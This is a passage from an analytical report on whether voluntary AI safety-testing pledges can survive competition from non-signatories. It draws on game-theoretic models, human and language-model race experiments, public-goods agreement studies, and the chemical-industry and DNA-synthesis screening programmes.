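The six-firm example has so far left out competition for customers. Now let each signatory lose 0.3 to each outsider, which gains that amount. With k signatories there are 6 − k outsiders, so the payoffs become:

Signatory: k − 2.5 − 0.3(6 − k) = 1.3k − 4.3

Outsider: k + 0.3k = 1.3k

Three signatories would now get −0.4 each and four would get 0.9 each, so the smallest worthwhile group rises to four. If one of the four left, the other three would abandon the agreement, and the firm that left would get 0 instead of 0.9. An outsider gets 5.2 and would get only 2.2 as the fifth signatory, so it stays out. For the same reason, a group of five would lose a member.

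Competition from outsiders makes the stable group larger here because the pledge needs more signatories to be worthwhile. If each signatory loses more than 0.75 to each outsider, the smallest worthwhile group has five members, and above 2.5 it has all six. Competition also doubles, from 1.5 to 3, what a firm gains by staying outside a group that will continue without it.

A larger threshold is a serious problem if some firms will never sign. Suppose three of the six refuse, on principle or because their government tells them to. If these outsiders take no business from the signatories, the other three can keep their pledge and earn 0.5 each. If each outsider takes 0.3 from each signatory, the signatories lose 0.4 each and abandon the pledge. The pledge breaks down once each outsider takes more than about 0.17 from each signatory. The model therefore supports the warning that outsiders will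 undermine a testing pledge, but only when they take enough business from the signatories.

Barrett also found that broad agreements tend to be stable when they achieve little. If waiting costs 5.5 instead of 2.5 and outsiders take no business, an agreement is worthwhile only if all six sign. All six do sign, but they gain 3 in total instead of 21. Lost business is an exception, because it raises the number of signatories needed without reducing the total that all six can gain.

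### Threats of retaliation

These firms decide only once. If the game repeats, they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. The simplest threat is that if anyone releases early, nobody will ever wait again. In the six-firm example without lost business, a firm that breaks an agreement among all six gets 5 instead of 3.5 in that round, then nothing in every later round. A patient firm would therefore keep its promise, and the same is true for any number of firms.

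Barrett objects that nobody would carry out such a threat. After a breach, all six firms would be better off if they forgave the offender and started again, and the offender knows this. Under a milder punishment, the offender waits alone for one round while the others release, and then all resume waiting. Each of the other firms gets 1 in that round but would get 3.5 if all six forgave and resumed at once, so this threat is not credible either. With only three firms in the market, the other two would each get 0.5 by forgiving and 1 by punishing, so they would carry out the punishment. Repeated play therefore sustains full cooperation among at most three such firms, which is also the size of the stable group when firms decide once.

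### A moving safety threshold

Retaliation matters more in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, where two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms build up capability at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). Safety, which stands for the state of research and institutions, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms risk a disaster only when the more capable one is above this safety threshold, and the hazard may rise with its distance above it. Firms that "pace" build up capability at speed g, in step with the threshold.

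Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β. The boundaries between low, intermediate and high danger depend on α, β and g. Fudenberg and Koh express the hazard of a race as an equivalent constant rate λ:

| Hazard of a race | What can last |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing |
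| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

If both firms race instead of pacing, each adds capability faster by 1 − g, and its profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than this, both firms find the race worth the danger. If a firm's rival will race in any case, the rival's progress will hurt the firm whether or not it slows down, so slowing down lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α. A leading firm will hold back against a rival that always races only if the hazard is above that level.

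One of their examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, the value of the future per unit of current profit is 0.40 if both firms pace from the threshold and about 0.345 if both race, so each prefers that both pace. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make racing the better choice if its rival races. A public pledge could help just by changing what each firm expects of the other.

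Such a pledge does not change the behavior of an outsider that will race whatever happens. When the level of danger is between the two cutoffs, where a pledge could otherwise have made a difference, a signatory's best reply to that outsider is to race as well. Above the upper cutoff, a firm with a lead gains by holding back for a while even against such a rival, and it needs no pledge to do so.

An outsider that is well behind the leader is less of a problem. The hazard depends on the more capable firm, so the leader can wait near the safety threshold while the outsider catches up. But if safety is too far behind capabilities, the leader prefers to keep racing, because a pause does not remove the danger from capabilities that already exist. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

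### What rivals cannot see

Rivals first see a capability when a firm deploys it, so the advantage of hiding progress grows with the lag, L, between development and deployment. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. Both then race at full speed, so the rival never catches up.

The longest lag an agreement can withstand depends on the danger. The values below come from their formulas, with the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 per period, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold. A period is the time a firm at full speed takes to add one unit of capability.

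| Hazard per period | Longest lag at which both firms keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None; they race even without a lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 periods |
| 0.75 | 0.27 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.61 periods |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

The periods have no fixed length in months, so the table can't show how much secrecy the AI industry could tolerate. In the table, secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough to justify restraint, because even a short lag then makes cheating worthwhile.

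Release delays could make this worse. If a company keeps training while it tests a finished model, a longer test widens the gap between what it has in-house and what its rivals can see. A testing pledge without disclosure might then make it harder for firms to agree on the speed of development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. This strengthens the case for Amodei's embedded evaluators, because their reports would reassure companies that are keeping their word as well as catch cheats.

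### Promises that depend on the rival

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge to the group's earlier model of a race between two developers. Before the race, each developer can offer to follow safety rules. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that signs and then cheats can face a penalty. A developer that openly refuses to sign faces none. But developers that are willing to sign also skip the safety rules when their rival refuses, so their commitment depends on their rival's.

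For example, suppose skipping safety carries a 60% risk of disaster and makes a developer 50% faster. Earnings here are shares of the prize per round, leaving out the much smaller sales along the way. Two safe developers earn 0.5 each, and two unsafe ones earn 0.3 each on average. Without a pledge, unsafe behaviour takes over at this level of risk, because against one opponent of each type, an always-safe developer earns 0.5 in total and an unsafe one earns 0.9.

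If the always-safe developer is replaced by one that is safe only under a mutual pledge, the new developer earns 0.5 against another signatory and 0.3 against an outsider, for a total of 0.8. The outsider earns 0.3 against each, for a total of 0.6, because no rival stays safe while it rushes. Signatories earn more, so the pledge spreads even though nobody punishes the outsider.

The penalty is for cheats, who sign the agreement to exploit honest partners. In the main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The cheat gains a lead of half a step in the first round but loses it within the next three, in a race of about 100 rounds. Cheats can survive when punishing them brings the punisher to a standstill. A penalty from an outside institution, which doesn't slow the honest developer, also reduces unsafe behaviour.

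In earlier work on penalties, Han and colleagues let safe developers punish any unsafe rival, even one that had made no pledge. Such penalties can suppress fast development even when the disaster risk is so low that developers earn more by rushing. Han and colleagues see an advantage in voluntary pledges because they leave non-signatories free to rush in such cases. This judgement considers only developers' earnings, so it does not hold for tests that protect the public.

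The model is also limited because it only considers developers in pairs. In a market of six, a promise that lapses whenever anyone refuses to sign gives every firm a veto. Conditional promises also need some means of enforcement. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* examines two countries that promise to match each other's emission cuts. If both are free to go back on these promises, the promises are "cheap talk" and emissions return to their original level.

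### Participation clauses, inspections and penalties

A minimum-participation clause sets how many parties must join before an agreement takes effect, which avoids the veto. In the six-firm example without lost business, suppose the pledge binds nobody unless all six sign. A firm then gets 3.5 if it stays and 0 if it leaves, because the others would stop waiting. Every signatory is therefore indispensable, as in the group of three.

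Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why countries with an incentive to free ride would accept a minimum participation clause. One reason is visible in the example. If the clause requires five signatories, the sixth firm gets 5 as an outsider, whereas without a clause only three firms would sign and it would get 3. Even a firm that hopes to stay out can therefore favour a high minimum, provided it expects the others to meet it.

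But the clause has to be binding. If one of six signatories left, the other five would still get 2.5 each by waiting, so they would be tempted to waive the clause, which would give the firm that left 5. No court can hold states to such a clause, but Barrett points out that firms can sign an enforceable contract where the law lets them cooperate. Where it doesn't, they may be unable to negotiate openly, and it is doubtful that they would decide as a group. Barrett also notes that most treaties have more parties than their minimum, which suggests that the clause often serves to coordinate countries rather than to deter free riders.

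Paying for inspections can increase the number of signatories needed to make an agreement worthwhile. Barrett argues that an agreement which deters firms from leaving also deters them from cheating, because a cheat can do no more harm than a firm that leaves. McEvoy and Stranlund object that this works only if the others can see who cheats. In their model, signatories pay for an inspector who fines violators. In the example, a signatory gains 1.5 by secretly releasing early, so if the largest possible fine is 2, the inspector must catch a cheat 75% of the time to deter this. If inspection costs each signatory 0.75, each gets k − 3.25, where k is the number of signatories, and the smallest worthwhile group rises from three to four.

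Inspections thus make an agreement harder to start but larger if it starts, and outsiders gain from this without paying for the inspector. Inspection errors raise the cost further. If the probabilities of a false accusation and of a missed violation add to 100% or more, no amount of inspection will deter cheating.

A penalty on outsiders changes their incentives directly. In the example, an outsider gains 1.5 by staying out of a group that carries on without it, so a penalty above 1.5 makes it join. When outsiders also take 0.3 from each signatory, the penalty has to exceed 3. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, includes a threat of trade restrictions against countries that have not joined. Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto climate agreement, which had no such threat. *Earth stewardship* describes a milder alternative proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, in which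 members of a climate agreement would give each other trade benefits that outsiders could not get.

Rewards for signatories have the same effect only if they are large enough. Suppose customers or governments give each firm that waits a bonus of 1. Signatories then get k − 1.5, and two firms are enough to make the pledge worthwhile. A third firm would get 1.5 by joining but gets 2 by staying out, so the stable group shrinks from three to two. A bonus above 1.5 brings in all six. Modest privileges, such as a slight preference in government purchasing, could therefore reduce participation if they make the pledge worthwhile for a smaller group.

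| Change to the six-firm example | Stable group | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Each outsider takes 0.3 from each signatory | 4 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Each signatory pays 0.75 for inspections | 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Each signatory receives a bonus of 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A binding clause requires all six | 6 | 3.5 | No outsiders |
| Each outsider pays a penalty of 2 | 6 | 3.5 | No outsiders |

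Even a large penalty for staying out does not guarantee that an agreement will start. If nobody has signed, no group exists to impose the penalty and nobody has a reason to join first. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to such an agreement creates, at best, a coordination game, in which firms or countries benefit from joining if they expect enough others to join. A government could remove this obstacle by penalising outsiders itself, but the pledge would then be close to a common rule.

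### Which conditions a pledge with outsiders fails to meet

Voluntary pledges therefore do not have to collapse. A pledge can last if each signatory knows that its own departure would end it, or if a binding clause has the same effect. It can also last if companies lose enough by staying out. And if companies have enough to lose from a disaster, they may hold back as long as they can see what their rivals are doing.

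Current AI pledges meet few of these conditions. Under the Seoul commitments, 16 companies each promised to follow their own thresholds, so one company's departure gives the others little reason to stop testing. A company that considers leaving can expect the rest to carry on, as a member of the group of four could in the example. If it stays, it must have another reason, perhaps its reputation or the ease of keeping a promise whose terms it sets itself. Similarly, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that countries may comply with treaties so often because they avoid those that would require much of them, a point Barrett takes up.

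Inspections and fines for cheats don't reduce an outsider's payoff and can even raise it. A conditional promise does reduce it, because signatories won't wait while an outsider sells. Its weakness is that a single firm that will never sign can end the waiting for everyone. Signatories can avoid this by requiring fewer than all firms to join, as long as those that do sign gain more from each other's caution than they lose to those that don't. In the six-firm example, three signatories facing three permanent outsiders benefit from waiting only if they lose no more than 0.17 to each outsider. No one has measured the equivalent figure for frontier AI, and it probably differs between an outsider with a leading model and one that is a year behind.

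## Experiments with people and language models

Several experiments show how people behave when caution costs them money and a rival doesn't have to share the cost. Two experiments from 2026 simulate an AI race, one between people and one between language models. Neither includes a pledge, so they can't show a pledge collapsing under competition. Older economics experiments include voluntary agreements that some players refuse to join, but they don't involve a race. No experiment so far combines a race with a voluntary agreement.

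### A race between two people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired up strangers online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. They adapted the game from the race model by Han and colleagues. In every round, both players choose at the same time whether to develop safely or unsafely. A safe move takes a player 1 step forward, and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. Each round also pays a small sum in an experimental currency, of which 100 units were worth £2:

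| Own move | If the rival plays safe | If the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units, and players who tie get 50 each. But a winner, unlike a loser, may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A winner who played unsafe in half of the rounds therefore faces a 30% risk if the maximum is 60%.

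Players who make the same choice in every round can expect these total earnings:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two safe players | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each of two unsafe players | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe player against a safe one | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe player against an unsafe one | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

A safe player with an unsafe rival does very badly in every version. The rules therefore build in the first three claims of the argument about pledges: caution slows a player down, the delayed player loses the prize, and the rival wins it. The experiment can only test whether people give up caution when a rival does, which is close to the fifth claim.

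Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before they collected any data, and both failed. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose the unsafe move 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

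They added the 10% version after people did not behave as their original model had predicted. Unsafe play was higher in that version, at 64.0%. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that control for age, sex and nationality and account for paired players influencing each other. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

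### What players responded to

The planned comparisons yielded little, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round on. They present these analyses as exploratory, and the patterns need confirmation in new data.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their rival had just done so. In the fullest regression, an unsafe move by the rival has a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) on the log-odds scale. It is therefore associated with odds of an unsafe reply e^0.607, or about 1.8, times as high as after a safe move. A player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either move would choose the unsafe one about 65% of the time. This estimate applies to players who had just played safe themselves and were roughly level in the race.

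The size of this effect depends on the method. The researchers preregistered a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. It gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057), which means the odds are about 1.3 times as high. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless all along, rather than from one player reacting to the other.

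The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes players less safe, is more fragile. After a round in which both players chose the safe move, each step of lead lowers the odds of an unsafe move by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). The coefficient is positive, meaning that players who are further ahead are more likely to move unsafely, in simpler regressions that assume a lead has the same effect whatever the players did last. It is also positive for players whose own last move was unsafe.

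Even if this result were solid, fear of losing might not explain it. In the game, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning earns more in every round by playing unsafe and risks nothing. A real developer in third place can still cause an accident and face lawsuits. The game also leaves out harm to other people, which many of the tests that developers promise are mainly meant to prevent.

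People were much less consistent than the players in the race models. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated players who were strongly inclined to copy successful strategies, unsafe play was almost universal at a maximum risk of 60% and almost absent at 90%. The human players showed no such drop. The simulation came closer to the human results only with much weaker imitation and more random behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about the sharp thresholds in the models by Han and colleagues, at least when they describe individuals playing for a few pounds.

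### The same race between language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models play the same two-player game. Each model played against a copy of itself and received the rules, standings and previous moves as text. A separate program kept score and revealed the moves only after both copies had answered.

The models differed enormously. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The human figure was 56%. Responses to the maximum risk varied just as much, as the shares of unsafe moves show:

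| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5's play changed more with the risk than that of any other model in the table. It played unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average rate of unsafe play, but the rival's last move hardly helped to predict its choices, whereas it was by far the best predictor of what people did next. Claude Sonnet 5 was more like people in this respect, though it played unsafe much less often.

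It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that is not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules and all questions about the payoff of a single round. But it correctly identified the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated it after a move 22% of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17% of the time. So a model can know the rules and return a valid move in every round without being able to follow the race. The seven models may well be better at this, but the main test does not show whether they are.

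In another check, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the same game in several stories. Six of the stories changed the model's behaviour when P stood for the safe move, but none did when Q stood for it. The choice of letter would not affect a player who understood the game.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two GPT models. The race models in economics mostly predict that danger increases with the number of competitors. Neither GPT model showed a steady increase in unsafe play. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because each additional player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

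The experiment provides little evidence about companies, mostly because the models' behaviour depended so heavily on how the prompt described the company. For some races, the researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive, with six levels of appetite for risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest executive than with the most cautious, depending on the model. In people, measured attitude to risk had almost no connection with unsafe play. A real developer also has customers, regulators and a reputation, and its managers can talk to their rivals. Like the human experiment, this one assumes the first three claims and tests only the response to a rival.

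### Agreements that leave someone out

Neither race includes an agreement that players can refuse to join. Economists usually study such agreements with a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping the money.

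Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players in groups of four form binding agreements. In each of 20 rounds, each player received 20 points and said whether they wanted to join an agreement to contribute all of them. The volunteers learned how many others had volunteered and then voted, and a single vote against blocked the agreement. If it passed, its members had to contribute all 20 points, while the other players could contribute any amount.

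In the less profitable version of the game, each point in the pot gave every player 0.4 points. If three players formed an agreement and the fourth contributed nothing, each member earned 23.3 points after a small fee, and the outsider earned 44. If nobody had contributed, everyone would have earned 20. Stability theory therefore predicts agreements of three, as in the six-firm example.

The players mostly rejected agreements that only three of the four had volunteered to join. These passed 23% of the time, compared with 69% when all four volunteered. In a more profitable version of the game, three members would have earned 38.3 points each, nearly twice as much as without any contributions, but they still passed the agreement only 37% of the time. Groups of four volunteers passed it 91% of the time.

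These results matter for the fourth claim, that a company loses more than it gains by signing. The game is designed so that whenever three players volunteer, each gains more than they lose by joining, yet the agreement usually fails. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfair outcomes. If companies react in the same way, a pledge could fail even though every signatory gains from it, because outsiders gain more. Agreements failed in the experiment even though outsiders took nothing from members, while a competitor with an untested model might take something from signatories.

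But the unanimity rule makes the players look more hostile than they were. If each of three volunteers votes in favour 72% of the time, independently of the others, all three do so only 37% of the time, so most individual votes may well have been in favour. A company's board, which answers to shareholders, might also find it harder than a student would to reject a profitable agreement out of resentment.

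Kosfeld and colleagues found that the option to form an agreement raised contributions overall. In the less profitable version, players contributed an average of 10.6 points out of 20, compared with 5.0 in groups without the option. In the more profitable version, the averages were 14.1 and 12.4, a difference that could be due to chance. But when an agreement failed in that version, contributions averaged only 8.5 points. A failed attempt may therefore leave a group worse off than no attempt, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.07).

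### Larger groups

Frontier AI has more than four developers, so it matters whether these results hold in larger groups. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld repeated the experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the payoffs so that an agreement covering a given share of the players, such as three quarters, was equally profitable at every group size. Each player now had 10 points per round.

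| Group size | Agreement passes when at least 75% volunteer, but not all | Agreement passes when all volunteer | Rounds with an agreement | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 61% | 39% | 6.0 |
| 8 | 11% | 86% | 15% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 13% | 60% | 11% | 2.4 |

The 60% in the bottom row is based on only five votes, because all twelve players rarely volunteered in the same round. Every player volunteered in 37% of attempts by groups of four and 2% of attempts by groups of twelve.

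The main obstacle was the minority of players, about 20%, who voted against every agreement that covered most of the group but left someone out. Nearly all of them voted for agreements that included everyone. Their share did not differ significantly between group sizes, but one such player is enough to block an agreement, and a larger group is more likely to contain at least one. Of the groups of four, 42% had at least one, compared with 77% of the groups of eight and 90% of the groups of twelve.

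After a vote blocked an agreement that nearly everyone wanted to join, between 86% and 92% of those who had volunteered did so again in the next round. The holdouts rarely changed their minds. When an agreement passed, outsiders were less selfish than the theory assumes. Members gave all 10 of their points, and Detemple and Kosfeld's averages imply that outsiders gave about 5 in groups of four, 2 in groups of eight and 4 in groups of twelve.

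The veto limits how far this experiment applies to existing AI pledges. None of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul could stop the others from signing. If a fifth of them had refused to accept outsiders, the pledge would have been smaller but could still have gone ahead. The experiment applies better to a pledge that takes effect only if every signatory agrees, or to a promise that lapses when any rival refuses to make it. In those cases, the results suggest that a few companies with strong feelings about fairness could do as much damage as a committed outsider.

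### Minimum numbers and weaker terms

In *Not It*, McEvoy tested a minimum-participation rule with groups of ten students. The students had a fixed time to join an agreement or opt out, and they could see each other's decisions in real time. The agreement took effect automatically once enough students had joined, and nobody paid if too few did. The minimum was always the smallest number of members for whom the agreement was worthwhile, which was three when contributing was cheap and six when it was expensive.

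In theory, players should hurry to opt out. When contributing is cheap, for example, once seven of the ten players have refused, the other three must all join to save the agreement, and they gain if they do. McEvoy found this behaviour mainly when contributing was expensive. Most of the first decisions were then refusals, and the agreement took effect in only 62% of trials. When contributing was cheap, most of the first players to decide joined, and the agreement took effect in 96%. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the higher cost and the higher minimum membership, because both changed together.

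The 96% contrasts with the results for Kosfeld and colleagues' players, who often rejected agreements of three, even though McEvoy's rule allowed up to seven free riders. A likely reason is that McEvoy's players had no second vote, so those who joined could not back out after learning how many others had refused. For a testing pledge, this favours a binding minimum that companies accept before they know who will stay out. As in the other public goods experiments, members gained by joining, so the fourth claim was again false by design. The experiment tests whether an agreement forms, but it can't show whether members would later leave.

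Weaker terms might also attract outsiders. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) compared different terms in groups of ten. Under the strictest, members had to contribute the amount that was best for all members together, and few players joined. Halving the weight that members had to give to each other's benefit should, in theory, have increased the size of stable agreements from three members to six, but it attracted no additional members.

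More players joined when the members could set the terms themselves. Each proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding for all of them. But members were less willing to contribute when other players stayed out. When all ten players had to take part, the same rule often brought contributions close to the best possible level. A later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), concluded that voluntary agreements achieve less cooperation than compulsory participation because of this tradeoff between the number of members and how much they commit to contributing.

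This is the closest laboratory evidence for the milder version of the fifth claim, that signatories weaken a pledge instead of leaving it. It also fits the Seoul commitments fairly well, because companies that can choose their own thresholds find it easy to sign and just as easy to ask less of themselves if their competitors don't sign.

Dannenberg and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which McEvoy and others let members break their commitments and pay for an outside enforcer. Average contributions fell, contrary to the prediction from McEvoy and Stranlund's model, in which the cost of inspections makes the stable group larger. If the experimental result carries over to AI, governments or customers may have to pay for the inspectors.

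## Voluntary safety programmes in other industries

Companies in other industries have made voluntary safety promises with far more at stake than the few pounds that players could lose in these experiments, and some of their programmes have lasted for decades. Chemical manufacturers, DNA suppliers and nuclear operators each set up a programme, and the three industries differ in how much a company could gain by staying out.

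### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

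The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. For example, members had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each decided how large the reduction would be. King and Lenox point out that a programme to use less office paper could meet this requirement. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which nobody else had to verify. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

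A company outside the association avoided these duties but probably saved little. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), which includes an interview with Lenox, reports that the programme had few costs and no means of enforcement. Non-members could still free ride on any improvement in the industry's image, a problem Jennifer Nash notes for trade associations in general.

To find out whether members became cleaner, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US plants must file if they handle large amounts of toxic chemicals. Their data cover 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. The number of member firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the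 plants.

Large firms and well-known brands joined more often, as expected of companies with reputations to protect. So did firms that polluted more than expected for their size and products. Joining did not make firms improve faster. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. The gap is smaller when King and Lenox compare plants instead of firms, with a rise of 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

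These figures don't prove that the programme slowed its members' improvement. A separate test covers only the years from 1990 and measures each firm against the rest of its sector. Members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record before and after it joined or left. Most members had joined at the start, so this comparison depends on the few that joined later or quit. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If those companies cleaned up in response, staying out was a disadvantage, and comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

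The record on accidents is better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Firms chose whether to join, so members and non-members may have differed from the outset. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore looked at differences in membership that came from regulatory pressure over pollution, which influenced whether a firm joined but should not have affected accidents at its plants in any other way. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they report that serious accidents, meaning those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, were less likely as a result of membership.

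A serious accident can kill a company's own workers and halt its production, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. That may be why the same codes reduced accidents but did not visibly reduce emissions. Similarly, an AI company may lose paying customers if its model invents facts, but if the model helps a stranger build a weapon, the harm falls mostly on people outside the company.

In 2005 the American Chemistry Council made certification by outside auditors compulsory for members of Responsible Care, its safety programme. Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. The auditors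 may have had little left to improve, because by 2002 only 25% of the programme went beyond US regulations, down from 87% in the late 1980s, according to Quality Digest.

Like Responsible Care, the Seoul commitments on AI let each company set its own thresholds and judge its own results. But a chemical company that joined Responsible Care did not have to hold back a product while its rivals sold theirs, so competition from non-members is a poor explanation for the programme's weak results on pollution. More likely, the programme required too little and had no way to enforce its requirements. An AI pledge could fail for the same reasons even if every developer signed it.

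### DNA suppliers that check their orders

Companies that make DNA to order sell mostly to legitimate researchers, but someone could order fragments of a dangerous virus and assemble them. In November 2009 five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and promised to compare every order with databases of dangerous sequences. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the original rules required a human expert to review each possible match and then accept the order, investigate the customer further or refuse to make the DNA.

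The consortium now has 36 members, which together hold about 80% of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank IFP, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. Most suppliers are therefore outside the consortium, although they can screen orders too.

What a supplier saves by skipping the checks is unusually well documented. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite these estimates for gene-length orders:

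| | Checking the sequence | Checking the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | £0.10 | £0.95 |
| Each order that the sequence check flags | £0.53 | £73 |

On average, an outsider saves about £1 per order, almost all of it on checking customers. Cheaper tools could reduce this advantage. In an experiment by Acelas and colleagues, a language model with a human reviewer cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with similar accuracy. But *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that screening becomes a heavier economic burden as the price per unit of DNA drops and orders multiply.

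For some orders, the delay from screening may matter more than the expense. About 5% of orders raise a flag, and reviewing one can take several hours, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* mentions the risk of losing customers who want faster delivery and fewer questions. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a supplier that skips it may win the order. He gives no figure for lost sales, and his company would benefit from a law that binds its rivals. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) also concluded that the market favours companies that don't pay for screening.

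Despite this disadvantage, the consortium grew from five members to 36. One reason may be that membership is useful in itself. Members interviewed for *Screening State of Play* valued a shared database of dangerous sequences, a common system for reporting suspicious orders, and advice from other suppliers. A company outside the consortium has to do without these or arrange its own.

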